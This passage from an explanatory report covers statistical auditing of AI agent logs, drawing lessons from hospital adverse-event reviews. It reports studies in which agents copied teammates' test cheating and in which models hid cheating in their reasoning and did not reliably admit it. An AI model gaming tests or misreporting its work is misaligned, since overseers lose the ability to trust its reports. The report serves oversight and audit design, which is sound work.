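The intervals above assume that each run in the sample adds new information, which is often untrue because failures share causes. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests that the same outside partner had built, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Finding all four again is therefore weaker evidence of a good search than finding four unrelated incidents would be.

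Agents can also pick up failures from one another. In a November 2026 study, Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that honest code could not pass. When agents could see that a teammate's cheat had passed the automatic check, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Most of the study's experiments used a single OpenAI model.

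Cheating also depended on the task and the model. On the first problem, cheating reached 30% in networks where the honest agents posted no warnings, but on the second, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. An auditor who read only runs of the second problem would have found no cheating. Claude Opus 5.5, which Vaid tested in teams, never cheated, so this kind of spread isn't inevitable.

Grouped failures matter most when an auditor reads whole batches of runs, which is tempting because runs from the same night or the same customer share a context. The loss of information depends on the size of the groups, *m*, and on the within-group correlation, *r*, which is zero if runs in a group are no more alike than any others and one if they all succeed or fail together:

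effective sample size = runs read / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

Suppose an auditor reads 60 groups of 50 runs, and the correlation is 0.1. The divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the 3,000 runs carry about as much information as 510 unrelated ones. Six failures in this sample provide about as much evidence as one failure in 510 unrelated runs. The estimate is still about 2,000 in the million, but the 95% interval is now roughly 50 to 11,000. If the auditor found no failures, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 5,900 instead of 1,000.

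The auditor can reduce this problem by spreading the sample across more groups. With two runs from each of 1,500 groups, the divisor is 1.1 and the sample loses almost no information. Choosing 3,000 runs individually at random from the million has nearly the same effect. Even then, the audit describes only the period it covers. An audit of this month's runs can't be used to predict the 2,000 failures that a bad software update could cause next month.

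### What hospital record reviews found

Hospitals have also dealt with missing reports for decades. Staff are supposed to report when patients are harmed, and researchers have compared those reports with the harm found in a random sample of medical records. The largest body of this work in the US comes from the inspector general of the federal health department (HHS OIG).

HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022) started with a random sample of 800 of the 1,076,344 patients on Medicare (public insurance for older and disabled Americans) who left hospital in October 2018. It dropped 30 because a hospital was under investigation or could not supply complete records. Nurses searched the records of the other 770 for "triggers", clues to possible harm such as a note that the patient had fallen. A second reviewer rechecked the records in which the nurses found nothing. Physicians read the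 complete record for 393 of those patients' 834 hospital admissions, confirmed or rejected each suspected harm, and looked for others.

The physicians found that 25% of patients had suffered harm from their care, which projects to about 258,000 people in one month. About half of them suffered temporary harm. For the rest, the harm prolonged their stay, was permanent, required life-saving treatment, or contributed to their death.

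The same report lists other studies that used versions of this trigger tool:

| Setting | Records reviewed | Share with harm |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare patients nationwide, 2008 | 780 | 27% |
| 10 hospitals, 2002–2007 | 2,341 | 18%, including harm present on admission |
| 3 hospitals, 2004 | 795 | 33% |
| 8 hospitals in one health system, 2007–2011 | 9,017 | 21%, or 33% including harm present on admission |
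| 24 hospitals, 2009–2012 | 21,007 | 26% |
| Children in 16 hospitals, 2007–2012 | 3,790 | 11%, including harm present on admission |
| 4 emergency departments, 2016–2017 | 2,594 | 9%, including harm present on admission |

Much of the variation comes from differences in the patients and in the definitions of harm. In the study of eight hospitals, counting harm that patients already had when they arrived raised the rate from 21% to 33%. In the 2022 report, counting only preventable harm would have lowered the rate from 25% to 13%. The triggers seem to work well. In the study of three hospitals, they picked up 354 of the 393 harmful events that researchers found, or 90%.

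The inspector general's office also traced each harmful event to the hospital where it happened and asked whether staff had captured it in an incident-reporting or other surveillance system. Its first such study, in 2012, found that hospitals had captured only 14% of events. AHRQ PSNet's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) summarises that study.

The office published its follow-up, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (Maxwell, 2025), in July 2025. It traced the 299 harmful events from its 2018 sample and received answers about 266. Hospitals had captured 94 of these (35%) and missed 49%. It was unclear whether they had captured the other 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The true capture rate was therefore between 35% and 51%, a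 clear improvement on the earlier 14%.

HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that in many of the missed cases, staff did not consider the event to be harm or said that capturing it was not standard practice, often because hospitals defined harm narrowly.

Of the 94 events that hospitals captured, 15 were serious enough that the hospital had to report them to the federal government or a state, but Maxwell found that hospitals had reported only five. Two of the ten unreported events contributed to a patient's death. If the same share of all 266 events was reportable, hospitals should have reported about 42, so the five reports amount to a reporting rate of roughly 12%. An earlier study by the same office found a similar rate of at most 9%, since 35 of 293 events met state reporting rules but hospitals had reported only three events.

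Conspicuous injuries are reported more often, but many still go unreported. A 2025 study listed on HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* page found that nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that caused major injury and led to hospitalization.

### What carries over to AI logs

The most useful idea for AI operators is to trace each failure through the reporting chain. If an audit finds six failures, comparing the estimated total with the 40 reports received shows that reports are missing. Tracing the six can also show why, for instance because no monitor flagged the failure or because an employee saw the flag and decided that it didn't count. The hospital studies suggest that the second reason could be common.

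To catch delayed harm, the inspector general's reviewers also sent physicians the record of every patient who returned to hospital within 30 days, even if the nurse had found nothing wrong. Operators could likewise give a second look to any run whose work somebody later reversed, refunded or redid.

The main difference is how common the failures are. When a quarter of patients suffer harm, a few mistakes by reviewers hardly change the result. In an audit of 3,000 runs, a reviewer who wrongly marks one faultless run in 1,000 as a failure will add about three false failures, which could be half of the six in the example. A second person should therefore check every run that the first reviewer marks, which takes little time because there are few of them.

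Rare failures also make it harder to measure progress. HHS OIG concluded that its samples were too small to effectively compare the 27% harm rate in 2008 with the 25% rate in 2018. An operator whose audits find six failures one year and three the next has much weaker evidence of improvement than OIG had.

Reviewers of AI logs will disagree too. In one of the hospital cases, staff did not report a bowel infection because they believed the patient had arrived with it, while the inspector general's physicians concluded that it had developed more than three days after admission. It can be just as debatable whether an agent deleted a file by mistake or followed a vague instruction. An audit should therefore give two estimates, one counting only the failures that reviewers agree on and one counting every failure that any reviewer marked. If two reviewers agree on four failures in 3,000 runs and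 each marks two more that the other rejects, the estimates are about 1,300 and 2,700 failures per million runs.

AI logs are in some ways better evidence than medical records, because software can record every tool call automatically, while a busy nurse may leave something out. But several people write a patient's record and may notice each other's mistakes, whereas much of an agent's log is the agent's own account. AISI found that models often did not mention their cheating in their written reasoning and did not reliably admit it when asked. Reviewers should therefore rely mainly on the tool calls and on the state of the files and accounts afterwards.

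Missing records are a much bigger problem when failures are rare. The inspector general's office dropped 30 of its 800 patients. If all 30 had suffered harm, the rate would have been about 28% instead of 25%. Suppose the same share of the 3,000 runs, about 112, had no usable log. The estimate would stay at 2,000 failures in the million if none of those runs failed, but would rise to about 39,000 if they all did. Runs that crash or go badly wrong may be the most likely to lose their logs, so an auditor should investigate runs with missing logs rather than just replace them with others.

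Some failures leave no trace even in a complete log, as when a driverless car scrapes a post and its sensors register nothing. An operator can estimate how many failures the log misses by staging some in the world instead of planting them in the records. It could scrape a test car lightly against a post 50 times and count how many scrapes the car records. If the car records 30, and an audit of the fleet's logs suggests 90 recorded scrapes in a year, the real number is about 90 / 0.6 = 150. For a software agent, the operator could make unwanted changes in a copy of the system and check whether they appear in the log.
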